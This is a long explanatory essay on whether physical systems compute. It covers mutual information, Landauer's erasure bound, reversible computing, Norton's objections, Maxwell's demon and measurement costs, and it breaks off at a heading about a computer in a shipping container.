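Mutual information can measure how reliable a transition is, but it can't identify the rule because it ignores labels. A NOT gate and a wire that copies a bit get the same score. To find out which device inverts the bit, we have to look at the pairs of input and output values.

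Dehghani also proposes a closure criterion for a system's autonomy, which requires some state of the system itself to select the next operation. His example is a droplet that bounces across a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes a wave, the waves fade slowly, and their slope steers the droplet, so the bath stores a trace of the droplet's recent path. In an experiment by Perrard, Fort and Couder, a shift in the timing of the bounces made the droplet retrace its path and erase the waves as it went. The waves share information with the droplet's past positions, but Dehghani counts this as memory and not yet as computation, since nobody has identified separated states and a reliable rule that connects them. The system also fails the closure criterion because the experimenters triggered the shift.

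This criterion cannot determine whether a device computes. The half adder fails it if a person works the switches, but a controller that only alternates between two operations passes. Dehghani states that closure concerns autonomy, not computational power. Mutual information does not establish autonomy either. A device's operations can correlate with its internal state because an outside experimenter is watching that state and choosing the operations.

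### Computers and their users

Horsman and colleagues add a requirement that none of these equations contains. They define physical computing as the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract evolution, such as working out 01 + 10 in binary. Something must encode the abstract problem in the system, let the system run, and decode its final state. It must also have a well-tested theory of the device, good enough to trust the result for untried inputs. On this account, the rock does not compute, because nobody encodes a problem in it and a map invented after seeing the answer cannot be used to predict it.

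The account handles the knowledgeable reader better than "given yourself" does. A teacher who types in a sum she already knows still encodes a problem and decodes a result, so the calculator computes even though she learns nothing. Horsman and colleagues insist that whether such a user is present is an objective fact, which an onlooker can test by watching a student use a calculator. The user doesn't have to be human or conscious, and can be another computer. If a cat walks across a keyboard and by chance types a program that solves a differential equation, the cat is not using the computer to solve it, because cats cannot encode or decode differential equations.

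On Horsman and colleagues' account, a machine stops computing when nothing is there to decode its output. They accept this consequence and compare the machine to an Egyptian inscription when nobody could read hieroglyphics, which they regard as only potentially a communication. Mutual information does not depend on a decoder, since the half adder's lights share 1.5 bits with its switches whether or not anyone is in the room. But it also doesn't show whether anyone is using them to add. Dehghani raises a different objection to Horsman and colleagues' framework, that it places no semantic restriction on representations and so remains open to the argument that everything computes.

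On Shagrir's semantic view, only states that represent something count as computational. The philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up this family of views as "no computation without representation". How much this excludes depends on what it takes for a state to represent something. If carrying information were enough, nearly every physical state would qualify, including the temperature of a rock in the sun.

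According to the University of Pittsburgh account, Sprevak also held that computers work on representations, which people create. He accepted that aliens could use a brick wall as their computer if they were willing to work out representations within it. They would still need to find states of the wall that respond to their inputs in the right way, using a map they had chosen before they knew the answers.

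## Erasure, heat and reversible computation

Whether the half adder adds depends partly on how people read its lights, but the minimum heat it releases when it loses information does not depend on their reading, because swapping the labels leaves every bit count unchanged. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit always releases at least a small, fixed amount of heat. His argument connects Shannon's entropy with the entropy that physicists use to analyse engines, and the connection is still disputed.

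### Landauer's bound

The exact state of a physical system consists of the position and momentum of every particle in it. All the possible exact states make up the system's phase space. A memory cell that stores a 0 could be in any of a vast number of exact states, so "0" corresponds to a region of phase space, and "1" to another. By Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics, a region of phase space can change shape as an isolated system evolves, but its volume stays the same.

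Suppose a cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0. The theorem applies to the cell and its surroundings taken together. Let the regions for 0 and 1 each have volume V, and let the surroundings start in a region of volume E. Before the reset, the possible joint states fill a volume of 2V × E. Afterwards the cell has to be in a region of volume V, so the surroundings must spread over twice as many states as before:

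2V × E = V × 2E.

Physical entropy is k times the natural logarithm of this volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so doubling the volume adds k ln 2. If the surroundings absorb the entropy as heat at temperature T, the heat is at least kT ln 2. This is Landauer's bound. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

One watt could power about 3.5 × 10²⁰ such erasures per second. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) points out that the entropy need not leave as heat and could instead disorder something in the environment.

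In Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert gives the general form of the bound for a single heat bath. The minimum is kT multiplied by the entropy that the memory loses, which is n × kT ln 2 for a loss of n bits.

Erasing a random bit can be thermodynamically reversible. Bennett compares it to slowly compressing a gas, which moves entropy into the surroundings and can be reversed by a slow expansion. A mechanism built to reset either value releases the same kT ln 2 of heat when the bit's value is already certain. Such a bit has no entropy to lose, so the total entropy of the world increases. Bennett compares this to a gas that expands freely to twice its volume, doing no work, and then has to be compressed back. Most bits inside a computer have values that are already certain, because the program and its input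 determine them.

### Computing without erasing

An operation is logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. An AND gate whose output is 0, for example, could have had any of three inputs. Bennett adds that a program can be irreversible without any instruction to delete data. If two branches of a program rejoin, the machine's state after the join does not show which branch it took.

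Some useful operations are reversible. Bennett's examples are adding one register to another, y := y + x, and subtracting it, y := y − x. The addition copies x into y if y starts at zero, and the subtraction clears y if y already equals x. Each operation undoes the other, so a machine can in principle delete one of two identical copies without dissipating heat, as long as it uses the other copy to do so.

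In 1973 Bennett extended this to whole programs. The method has three stages:

1. Compute. The machine runs the program in reversible steps and stores every intermediate result that an ordinary computer would overwrite.
2. Copy. It copies the answer into a blank register.
3. Uncompute. It runs the first stage backwards, which returns all the working memory to blank.

Suppose a program finds the sum of the half adder's two switches and stores it in one register, then checks whether the sum is 1 and stores "yes" or "no" in another. The machine copies this answer, uses the sum to clear the original answer, and then uses the switches to clear the sum. Only the switch settings and the copied answer remain. No two states merge at any step, so Landauer's bound for the whole run is zero.

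According to Bennett, this works for any deterministic computation that is allowed to keep a copy of its input, and it need not take much more time or memory than the original. *Information is physical* (Landauer, 1991) likewise states that a computer has no unavoidable energy requirement per step.

Computing with arbitrarily little heat requires idealized conditions. One of the designs Bennett cites computes with perfectly hard spheres that collide without friction. In another, which he calls a Brownian computer, thermal motion moves the machine forwards and backwards through its steps, while a weak force pulls it forwards on average. The energy it dissipates as heat per step approaches zero only as its speed approaches zero.

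### The half adder's heat account

Real toggle switches and lights dissipate far more energy than kT ln 2, so this example uses tiny memory cells to hold the two switch settings and the sum. Coin tosses still choose the settings, so the settings have an entropy of 2 bits and the sum has an entropy of 1.5 bits.

| What the machine does | Least entropy sent to the surroundings | Least heat at 300 K |
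|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the inputs with the sum | 0.5 bit | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| Keeps the inputs and wipes the sum without consulting them | 1.5 bits | 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| Keeps the inputs and uncomputes the sum | 0 | 0 |

Overwriting reduces the entropy of the memory from 2 bits to 1.5. If no other record of the tosses exists, the missing half bit has only moved from the memory to the surroundings. If someone wrote the tosses in a notebook, the notebook still determines them, and the overwriting has created half a bit of entropy.

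In the second case, writing the sum into a blank register need not add any entropy to the surroundings, because the inputs and the sum together still have an entropy of 2 bits. The wiping mechanism then acts on the sum's register alone. That register has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so wiping it must add at least 1.5 bits to the surroundings. The memory as a whole still has an entropy of 2 bits after the wipe, because the inputs determined the sum. Total entropy therefore rises by at least 1.5 bits, the mutual information between the inputs and the sum.

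The same reasoning applies to any two correlated records, X and Y. A mechanism that erases Y without using X must release at least H(Y) of entropy into its surroundings, while one that makes full use of X need only release H(Y|X). The difference is the mutual information, I(X;Y). For example, if a copy of a fair bit is wrong one time in ten, erasing the copy without using the original releases at least 1 bit. Using the original lowers this minimum by 0.53 bit, to 0.47 bit.

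Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, argue that Landauer's principle is about this loss. They define the principle as the increase in entropy when computed bits, which are correlated with other bits, are "thermalized in isolation". This means that the bits randomise through contact with their surroundings while the machine makes no use of the correlation. They give a different name to the rule that entropy leaving a memory must appear elsewhere, because such a transfer can be reversible. In their view, confusing the two has caused much of the controversy in the field.

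On this account, mutual information measures the heat wasted by erasing one record without using the other. Measuring the heat would still not reveal which function a device computes, because all 36 circuits that use three different outputs produce the same amount. Two plain wires would produce more, because erasing their copies of the switch settings separately wastes 2 bits' worth of heat.

### Measured heat

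For half a century, nobody could measure amounts of heat this small. Antoine Bérut and colleagues reported the first test in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). They used a laser to create two wells separated by a barrier, and stored the bit in which well a bead was in. The bead was too small to measure its heat with a thermometer, so they calculated the heat from its path. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that any change in the bead's energy is the work done on it plus the heat it absorbs, so a record of its position in a known potential is enough. The average heat approached kT ln 2 as the erasures became slower. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a longer account.

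Some experiments have found values below kT ln 2 without contradicting Landauer's principle. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes a test in which the experimenters could not fully control the shape of the wells and so could not erase the bit completely. The limit for this partial erasure was between 0.13 and 0.49 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for a full bit. The review also covers wells of unequal shape, for which erasure can take less work than kT ln 2. This is expected if the particle ends up in the roomier well, because the extra room offsets part of the memory's loss of entropy.

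The most precise recent tests use a cantilever, a tiny springboard whose tip moves by about a nanometre at room temperature. A feedback loop changes the voltage on a nearby electrode whenever the tip crosses the midpoint, which makes the tip behave as if it were in one of two wells. The well it occupies represents the bit. To erase the bit, the experimenters merge the two wells, move the merged well to the chosen side, and restore the original pair. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) report in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* that slow erasures come within 1% of Landauer's bound.

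Speed costs extra. From simulations of the device, Barros and colleagues find that the average work for slow erasures is about

W = kT (ln 2 + 4.2 t₀/τ),

where τ is the duration of the erasure and t₀ is the cantilever's period, just under a millisecond. An erasure that lasts ten periods therefore takes about 1.1 kT, or 1.6 times the bound. The formula fails for erasures shorter than about two periods, the time the cantilever needs to exchange heat with the air. In the limit of weak friction, squeezing the memory into half its range doubles its temperature, and the minimum average work rises from 0.69 kT to kT. The simple procedure also starts to leave the tip in the wrong well. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation to find better procedures, and these failed only between 0.1% and 1% of the time at speeds where the simple one broke down.

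With a similar cantilever, Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit using 0.54 kT of work, 22% below the bound. They delayed the feedback loop's switch between wells until the tip had gone a set distance past the midpoint. Each late switch drained energy from the cantilever and cooled it. Dago and Bellon do not claim to have broken Landauer's principle, because the feedback loop has to store which well the tip came from. They point out that with a very long delay, the measured work would be zero, but clearing the loop's own bit would take the full kT ln 2. As with the notebook of coin tosses, an account of the heat is complete only if it includes every record correlated with the memory.

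### Norton's objections

The philosopher John Norton has long argued that Landauer's principle has no sound general proof. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), he objected that the usual derivations wrongly assume that erasure must compress the memory's phase space. He argued that a machine can reset a cell by moving the part of phase space the cell occupies, without changing that part's volume.

The physicists Jordan and Manikandan answered in *Some Like It Hot* (2019) with a point from Landauer's original article. Relocation requires a different operation for each stored value, since a 0 must stay and a 1 must move. Whoever chooses the operation must know the value, so a record of it remains in the chooser's memory. Norton replied that this describes how familiar computers work but does not prove that every possible eraser must work that way.

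*The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton 2025) narrows the disagreement. Norton calls an erasure "weak" if one procedure resets both values but may leave a trace of the old value in the surroundings, and "strong" if it leaves no trace. For example, a box could store a bit by trapping a single molecule in its left or right half. A quarter turn of the box gives the molecule the same horizontal position whichever half it started in, but its height now records the bit. Norton finds no minimum entropy increase for weak erasure. For strong erasure between equal regions, he derives a minimum of k ln 2 from Liouville's theorem. The derivation needs coarse-graining because exact states never merge, so the final states count as one only when grouped together. In a footnote, he limits one of his earlier relocation arguments to weak erasure. He and his opponents now agree on the figure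 for strong erasure between equal regions, although he denies that information has anything to do with it.

A second objection is that only some probabilities give a thermodynamic entropy. A free molecule in thermal equilibrium moves through the whole box, and the probability that it is in the left half reflects how much time it spends there. *Too Good to Be True* (Norton, 2026) calls this kind of probability dynamic. A molecule that stores a bit must stay where it is, so a probability of one half expresses only someone's ignorance. The paper calls this kind static and argues that only dynamic probabilities give a thermodynamic entropy. A popular article, *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* (Norton, 2026), compares the shared formula to the mean and the variance, which appear in many fields without connecting them.

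The two sides give different minimum heats for erasing a biased bit. If a cell holds 0 nine times in ten, its Shannon entropy is 0.47 bit, and the general form of Landauer's bound puts the minimum heat at 0.33 kT. Norton's minimum for strong erasure is still 0.69 kT, and he observes that no procedure in the literature produces less heat.

Standard statistical physics seems to allow one. Before lowering the barrier, the experimenter slowly raises the floor of the well for 1, until a freely wandering particle would spend nine-tenths of its time in the other well. The experimenter then lowers the barrier, pushes the particle to the 0 side and restores the wells. The steps are the same for both values. On average, erasing a 0 this way releases 0.11 kT and erasing a 1 releases 2.30 kT, which gives a weighted average of 0.33 kT. Norton considers a similar scheme with a movable partition and gets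 the same two amounts. He rejects it partly because the partition needs different machinery for each value, which the raised floor appears to avoid. His other reason still applies, because the unequal heat leaves a trace of the old value, so he would count this as weak erasure.

The dispute affects the half adder, because erasing the sum with only 1.5 bits' worth of heat requires a procedure tuned to the odds of the three outputs, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Jordan and Manikandan's procedure lowers all the barriers and lets the particle spread evenly across the states. For three states, this releases kT ln 3 of heat, or 1.58 bits' worth, whatever the odds. If each switch is up only one time in ten, the inputs and the sum share 0.76 bit, but the untuned procedure still releases 1.58 bits' worth of heat. Heat therefore matches mutual information only on average, and only when the machine is designed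 for the actual odds.

Norton's most far-reaching objection is that all these calculations ignore thermal fluctuations. A molecular process can run backwards by chance. If W₁ is the probability of finding the system back in its initial state and W₂ the probability of finding it in the intended final state, the entropy created is

ΔS = k ln (W₂/W₁).

Norton holds that every step a machine takes must create entropy, about 3k for odds of 20 to 1 that the step completes. That is more than four times k ln 2, the minimum for erasing one bit. If he is right, uncomputing must create entropy even in principle, and a long reversible computation could create more entropy than the erasures it avoids.

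Bennett thinks explicit models such as the Brownian computer largely answer the claim that reversible steps must dissipate energy. Norton replies that the computer's wandering through its possible states is equivalent to the free expansion of a gas, a textbook irreversible process. Jordan and Manikandan argue that their erasure does not depend on lucky fluctuations, because outside work drives it to completion. Norton answers that the electric field doing this work and the circuits that control it also fluctuate.

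In the cantilever experiments, fewer than one in a thousand slow erasures failed. At that failure rate, Norton's formula gives at least 6.9k of entropy, ten times Landauer's figure, but the measured work was close to 0.69 kT. However, the experimenters counted only the work done on the cantilever. Norton's claim is about the total, and the control electronics used vastly more energy. The results therefore don't settle whether Norton is right, but they show that the dissipation required to suppress fluctuations need not occur in the memory itself.

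### Reusing the machine

Wolpert has a more practical objection to reversible computing. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he argues that a reversible machine must store enough information to undo its computation. Before it can run again, it must erase both that information and the old input, which cancels the energy savings.

Bennett's third stage answers the first half of the argument, because uncomputing clears the working memory without erasing it. The old input remains, however. In the half adder, the machine can uncompute the sum without releasing heat, but clearing the two switch settings to make room for new ones must release 2 bits' worth of heat, or 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that overwrites its inputs must release 0.5 bit's worth when it does so and another 1.5 bits' worth when it clears the sum, which also makes 2. As Wolpert says, the reversible machine therefore saves no heat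 over a full cycle compared with the machine that overwrites its inputs. It does save 1.5 bits' worth compared with a machine that wipes the sum and the inputs separately, which must release 3.5 bits' worth.

The saving can be much larger when a program produces more intermediate results. Suppose a program tests whether a random thousand-digit number is prime and resets a billion bits of working memory along the way. Each reset releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, for a total of at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹² joules. A reversible version could uncompute the working memory and the answer, leaving only the 3,322 bits of the number to clear. The minimum heat from clearing those bits is about 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 300,000 times less.

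Wolpert could reply that an ideal irreversible machine would do equally well. In *The Stochastic Thermodynamics of Computation* (2019), he explains that any function, including a logically irreversible one, can be computed without creating entropy if the designer can make the machine's parts interact in any way. But he stresses that designers rarely have this freedom, since they build computers from gates that each act on only a few bits. Reversible gates let a machine made of small parts keep correlations that ordinary gates would discard.

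The heat attributed to a machine also depends on what counts as part of the machine. Wolpert attributes much of the confusion in the literature to papers that don't specify where the heat from resetting a computer's internal variables is counted. If the thousand-digit number is a copy from a file that someone is keeping, the machine can subtract the file's version from its own and clear its input without having to release heat. That heat is instead released when someone eventually deletes the file.

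### Real computers

In *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024) call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers. A machine can reach the bound only if its designer is free to use any physical process. Real computers have to finish quickly, and speed limit theorems show that the less time a computer has, the more entropy it must create. Most digital chips also create entropy by repeating the same physical process at every tick of a clock.

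Building a computer from separate parts creates additional entropy. Wolpert and colleagues give the example of a machine that erases two correlated bits in parallel. Each eraser may reach Landauer's bound by itself, but the pair still creates entropy. In the half adder, erasing the two lights separately wastes the 0.31 bit of mutual information between them.

The bound can even be zero for a machine that uses plenty of energy. If a half adder receives two new coin tosses every second, its entropy is the same at the end of each cycle as at the start, so the bound for the cycle is zero. To work out how much energy such a machine must use, Wolpert and colleagues apply stochastic thermodynamics, a branch of physics that tracks heat, work and entropy in systems that change quickly and are far from equilibrium.

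Estimates of how far real hardware is above the bound vary widely. Jordan and Manikandan say that silicon devices exceed it by a factor of about a thousand, and Physics World reported a factor of more than a thousand in its coverage of the 2012 experiment. In the interview notes, Wolpert puts silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude from the limit. Some of the difference may come from counting a single device in one case and a whole computer in the other. Living cells operate much closer to the bound. Wolpert and colleagues place ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, within one order of magnitude of it, although Wolpert earlier estimated about two.

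Silicon circuits dissipate far more energy than erasure requires, so avoiding erasure saves little unless engineers also recover the rest of the wasted energy. Frank and Shukla believe that conventional chips are nearing firm limits on their efficiency, and that reversible computing is the only general digital alternative that could exceed those limits. They leave open how much energy a reversible machine must dissipate at a given speed.

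## What it costs to acquire information

Clearing a random bit from memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, by Landauer's bound. Acquiring the bit may also release heat. If it always did, heat might offer a physical test for computation, at least for anyone who defines computation as the creation of mutual information. The question goes back to a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.

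Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a small hole in it. A tiny being, later nicknamed Maxwell's demon, watches the molecules and opens the hole only when a fast one approaches from the right or a slow one from the left. The left side grows hot and the right side cold, apparently without any work. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, treat the demon as any device that measures a system at the scale of its thermal fluctuations and then acts on the result.

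### The Szilard engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon to its simplest form, with a single molecule in a box kept at temperature T:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. It checks which half the molecule is in.
3. It attaches a weight so that the molecule lifts it by pushing the partition into the empty half. The molecule absorbs heat from the surroundings as it pushes.
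4. When the partition reaches the end wall, the molecule has the whole box again and the demon can start over.

Each cycle yields kT ln 2 of work. The energy comes from the surroundings, and the demon contributes only a correlation between its memory and the molecule's position. Without that correlation, it would attach the weight to the wrong side half the time.

Sagawa and Ueda give the general limit. For an engine that returns to its starting state at a single temperature, the average work per cycle is at most

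W = kT × I,

where I is the mutual information between the engine and the measurement result. The formula uses natural units, called nats, and one bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nat.

Suppose the demon misreads the molecule's position one time in ten. Its memory then holds 0.53 bit, or 0.368 nat, of information about the molecule. If the demon always moved the partition all the way, it would sometimes have to compress the molecule into zero volume, which would take unlimited work. The best strategy is to stop when nine-tenths of the box is on the side where the demon recorded the molecule. A correct reading then yields kT ln 1.8, or 0.59 kT, of work, and a wrong one uses kT ln 5, or 1.61 kT. The average yield is 0.368 kT, which equals the limit of kT per nat.

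Toyabe and colleagues built an engine of this kind in 2010, as Sagawa and Ueda recount. A plastic bead in water jiggled around a circle, which an electric field made into the equivalent of a spiral staircase. A camera recorded the bead's position every 40 milliseconds. Whenever thermal motion had carried the bead far enough up a step, a computer switched the field to stop it sliding back. With the quickest switching, the bead gained 0.062 kT more energy than the field supplied, from 0.22 nat of information, which is 28% of the limit. The switching was too sudden to be efficient, and the computer didn't use the readings taken when the bead was elsewhere.

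### Yudkowsky's claim

In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, Yudkowsky claims that one subsystem cannot gain mutual information with another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. If it could, he argues, someone could build a Maxwell's demon. He concludes that forming accurate beliefs takes thermodynamic work.

Two systems can gain mutual information only by interacting, either directly or through a third system. By the data-processing inequality, they cannot gain any if they evolve separately. Two thermometers placed in the same room, for example, gain mutual information through the air without interacting directly.

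The requirement of work is harder to assess. Yudkowsky's example has a demon, M, and a glass of water, Y, with four equally likely states each. The demon knows the water's state, so the possible combinations are M1Y1, M2Y2, M3Y3 and M4Y4. Their joint entropy is

H(M,Y) = H(M) + H(Y) − I(M;Y) = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits.

The demon then uses its knowledge to put the water into state Y1, whatever state it was in. The four combinations become M1Y1, M2Y1, M3Y1 and M4Y1. The water now has no entropy, so it is cold, and the mutual information is gone. Four starting states still lead to four different final states, as Liouville's theorem requires.

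This example begins after the demon has learned the water's state. To find out what the learning requires, we can start one step earlier, with the demon's memory blank in state M1. An error-free measurement leaves M1Y1 unchanged and takes M1Y2 to M2Y2, M1Y3 to M3Y3 and M1Y4 to M4Y4. No two states merge in this step either. The table lists the entropies, in bits, throughout the process.

| Stage | H(M) | H(Y) | I(M;Y) | H(M,Y) |
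|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank memory, warm water | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After the measurement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After cooling the water | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After clearing the memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint entropy stays at 2 bits until the last step. The measurement can therefore create 2 bits of mutual information without sending any entropy into the surroundings, and it need not take any work. Clearing the memory then takes at least 2 kT ln 2 of work, which is also the most that the demon could gain by letting the cold water warm up again. Yudkowsky's claim holds for the full cycle but not for a single measurement into a blank memory.

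He mentions the view that the work goes into erasing old observations, but calls the distinction a matter of words and perspective. It makes a practical difference, though, because a demon with a large supply of blank memory can put off the work of erasure until the supply runs out. The demon can also undo an error-free measurement while the water is still in the recorded state. This clears the memory, so mutual information rises and falls with no minimum release of heat, although the demon gains nothing from it.

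Norton and another philosopher, John Earman, designed a demon that seems never to have to dissipate heat. Its memory starts in state L, which also serves as the record for "left". If the molecule is on the left, the demon runs one routine and its memory stays at L. If the molecule is on the right, the memory changes to R, and the demon runs another routine that ends by changing R back to L. Each routine is reversible by itself, since the second one only resets a memory known to be in state R. Bennett replies that the two routines rejoin at the start of the next cycle, and that rejoining branches is logically irreversible, so the demon must dissipate heat at that point.

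Bennett finds more merit in another of their objections, that if Landauer's principle follows from the second law, it cannot be independent evidence that demons obey that law. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but still finds it useful for explaining where a demon must expend energy.

### Bounds for measurement and erasure

Szilard thought that the measurement must have the cost. In 1951 the physicist Léon Brillouin agreed, on the basis of a specific model in which measuring took more than kT ln 2 of work. Bennett later moved the cost to erasure. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, showed that either answer can be right, depending on how someone builds the memory. Their bounds on the average work are

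W(measure) ≥ ΔF − kT (H − I)

W(erase) ≥ kT H − ΔF.

Here H is the entropy of the recorded results and I is their mutual information with the measured system, both in nats. ΔF is the average change in the memory's free energy, roughly its capacity to do work, when it goes from blank to holding a result. Adding the two bounds cancels H and ΔF:

W(measure) + W(erase) ≥ kT I.

The bounds assume that the machine clears the memory without using the measured system, so they do not apply to a demon that undoes its measurement.

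If the memory's two states are physically alike, ΔF is zero. An error-free measurement has I = H, so the minimum work it requires is also zero, and only erasure has to use work, as Bennett said.

Sagawa and Ueda also describe a memory that reverses this result. A molecule sits in a box with a partition that puts four-fifths of the space on the left and one-fifth on the right. The left side means 0, the blank state, and the right side means 1. Recording a 0 takes no work, while recording a 1 squeezes the molecule into a quarter of the space it had and takes kT ln 4. Recording a fair bit therefore takes kT ln 2 on average. To erase the bit, the demon first slides the partition to the middle, which yields 0.22 kT of work on average. It then removes the partition and squeezes the molecule back into the left four-fifths, which takes 0.22 kT. Erasure therefore takes no net work, and measurement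 takes all of it. The two memories differ physically, so the distinction that Yudkowsky dismissed is more than a choice of words.

The proof covers classical systems and, with an extra assumption, quantum ones. Raoul Dillenschneider and Eric Lutz published a comment on it in 2010, and Sagawa and Ueda replied. *Counterexamples to the Theory of Thermodynamics With Feedback* (2013) disputes their wider theory. *Minimal energy cost of thermodynamic information processes only with entanglement transfer* (2013) derives a tighter quantum bound for measurement.

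### A memory that is wrong one time in ten

Suppose a memory with two physically alike states records a fair bit. The minimum work then depends on how often the record is wrong.

| Error rate | Mutual information | Least work to measure | Least work to erase | Least total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit (0.693 nat) | 0 | 0.693 kT | 0.693 kT |
| 10% | 0.53 bit (0.368 nat) | −0.325 kT | 0.693 kT | 0.368 kT |
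| 50% | 0 | −0.693 kT | 0.693 kT | 0 |

A negative figure means that the memory could supply work during the measurement. For example, at an error rate of 50%, the memory records nothing about the system. Its particle starts on the side that represents 0 and ends up on either side at random, like a gas expanding to twice its volume. A well-designed device could draw kT ln 2 of work from this expansion. At an error rate of 10%, part of the memory's final entropy comes from the same kind of random spreading, and the device could draw up to 0.325 kT of work from it.

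A real sensor would probably not use this opportunity. If its measurement neither requires nor yields work, the full cycle takes 0.693 kT of work, but a Szilard engine can extract at most 0.368 kT from the information. The difference is the extra work needed because the errors must be erased along with the information.

### Heat as a test for computation

Computation doesn't require a minimum release of heat, because Bennett's compute, copy and uncompute method avoids it. Bennett adds that some processes in living cells, such as copying DNA into RNA, appear to be reversible in practice as well as in principle. Norton would object that every step of a molecular machine must create entropy to overcome thermal fluctuations. If so, other molecular processes that reliably reach completion also create entropy, so creating it still doesn't distinguish the ones that compute.

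Releasing heat is not sufficient either. A one-kilogram rock that cools by one degree after sunset releases roughly 800 joules, which is the minimum heat that Landauer's bound requires for erasing about 3 × 10²³ bits. Requiring the process to lose information as well would not exclude the rock, because its temperature at sunset carries information about how sunny the afternoon was, and most of that information is gone by morning.

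Measuring heat can still expose a mistake. If a device is said to clear random bits but releases less heat than the bound, either it has not cleared them or the account omits something, such as the record kept by the feedback loop in Dago and Bellon's cantilever experiment. But passing this test doesn't show what a device does, because any device that releases enough heat will pass.

The heat a computation releases also depends on where the computation begins and ends. Maroney and Timpson (2017), in *How is there a Physics of Information?*, describe an extreme case called stationary computing. A reversible computation only rearranges a set of possible states, so someone can leave the system alone and rearrange the labels on its states instead. A motionless rock then appears to carry out the computation without releasing any heat. They argue that the person who encodes the problem or decodes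 the answer is doing the computation, so any heat released in those steps must be counted too.

Maroney and Timpson also discuss an example they credit to the philosopher James Ladyman, a room full of boxes labelled with pairs of numbers. Someone who wants to add two numbers finds the right box and presses a button, and a light comes on behind an answer printed in advance. No single box adds anything, but Maroney and Timpson allow that the whole room might, provided that we count the physical resources used in choosing the box. They accept that to know which resources to count, we have to know what task the system is performing and for whom, and they trace the physical resources that information processing requires to the needs of physically embodied agents. On their account, we can't identify a computation by the resources it uses, because we have to identify the computation before we can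 work out what those resources are.

### One device, two computations

Swapping labels leaves the minimum heat unchanged, as it did for the half adder. Maroney and Timpson point out that an AND gate becomes an OR gate if we swap 0 and 1 on every input and output. With fair inputs, either gate reduces 2 bits to 0.81 bit, so overwriting the inputs with the output must release at least 1.19 bits' worth of heat under both descriptions.

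Grouping the physical states differently causes more trouble. *The physics of implementing logic* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2019) extends an example of Shagrir's to a device with low, middle and high voltage ranges. The device has two elements that independently follow the same rule, which turns a low voltage into a middle one and a middle or high voltage into a low one.

| Voltage before | Voltage after | Middle and high both mean 1 | Low and middle both mean 0 |
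|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Middle | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Middle | Low | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| High | Low | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

The element is a reversible NOT gate on the first reading and an irreversible reset of every bit to 0 on the second. Landauer's principle seems to require the element to release a minimum amount of heat on the second reading but not on the first, although the physical process is the same. Hemmo and Shenker argue that if both computations really occur, the principle cannot be universally true.

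They consider two ways to save the principle. The minimum heat could be the sum of the minimums for all the computations the device implements, or the largest of them. They reject both because either would make the connection between logic and heat too weak. Anyone could also explain away an awkward result by supposing that the device carries out further, hidden computations, which would make the principle almost impossible to refute.

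Counting all of the memory's entropy removes the contradiction. Sagawa and Ueda's analysis of unequal memories divides the total into the entropy of the recorded values and the average physical entropy within each value. If the three voltages are equally likely at the start and physically alike apart from the voltage, the element's entropy falls from 1.58 bits to 0.92 bit. Both readings give this loss once they include the average entropy within each value.

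| Reading | Loss in recorded values | Loss within values | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT gate | 0 | 0.67 bit | 0.67 bit |
| Reset to 0 | 0.92 bit | −0.25 bit | 0.67 bit |

The NOT gate loses entropy because it maps both voltages that represent 1, middle and high, to the same low voltage. The reset gains some entropy within the value 0 because its output voltage still depends on whether the original voltage was low. Each operation releases at least 0.46 kT of heat.

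This answer implies that Hemmo and Shenker are partly right, since the logical operation alone does not determine the minimum heat. It also requires someone to decide which physical differences belong to the device. Hemmo and Shenker give the example of a computer whose voltages carry one computation while its position on a laboratory table carries another. Each set of states is part of the background for the other computation, so entropy assigned to the memory in one account may belong to the surroundings in the other. They hope to find physical facts that single out one computation, but they say this would require a theory on which the mind is identical to the brain.

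The device gives off the same amount of heat whichever account we choose. A measurement of 0.46 kT per operation would fit the NOT gate and the reset equally well.

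## The difference between carrying information and representing

A rock in the sun carries information about the weather but does not represent it, so a definition of representation based on mutual information needs a further condition. Flint (2021) looks for such a condition in physics in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. He wants to test whether knowledge is building up in a given region of a physical system, without assuming in advance which parts are agents, computers or beliefs.

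### A computer in a shipping container

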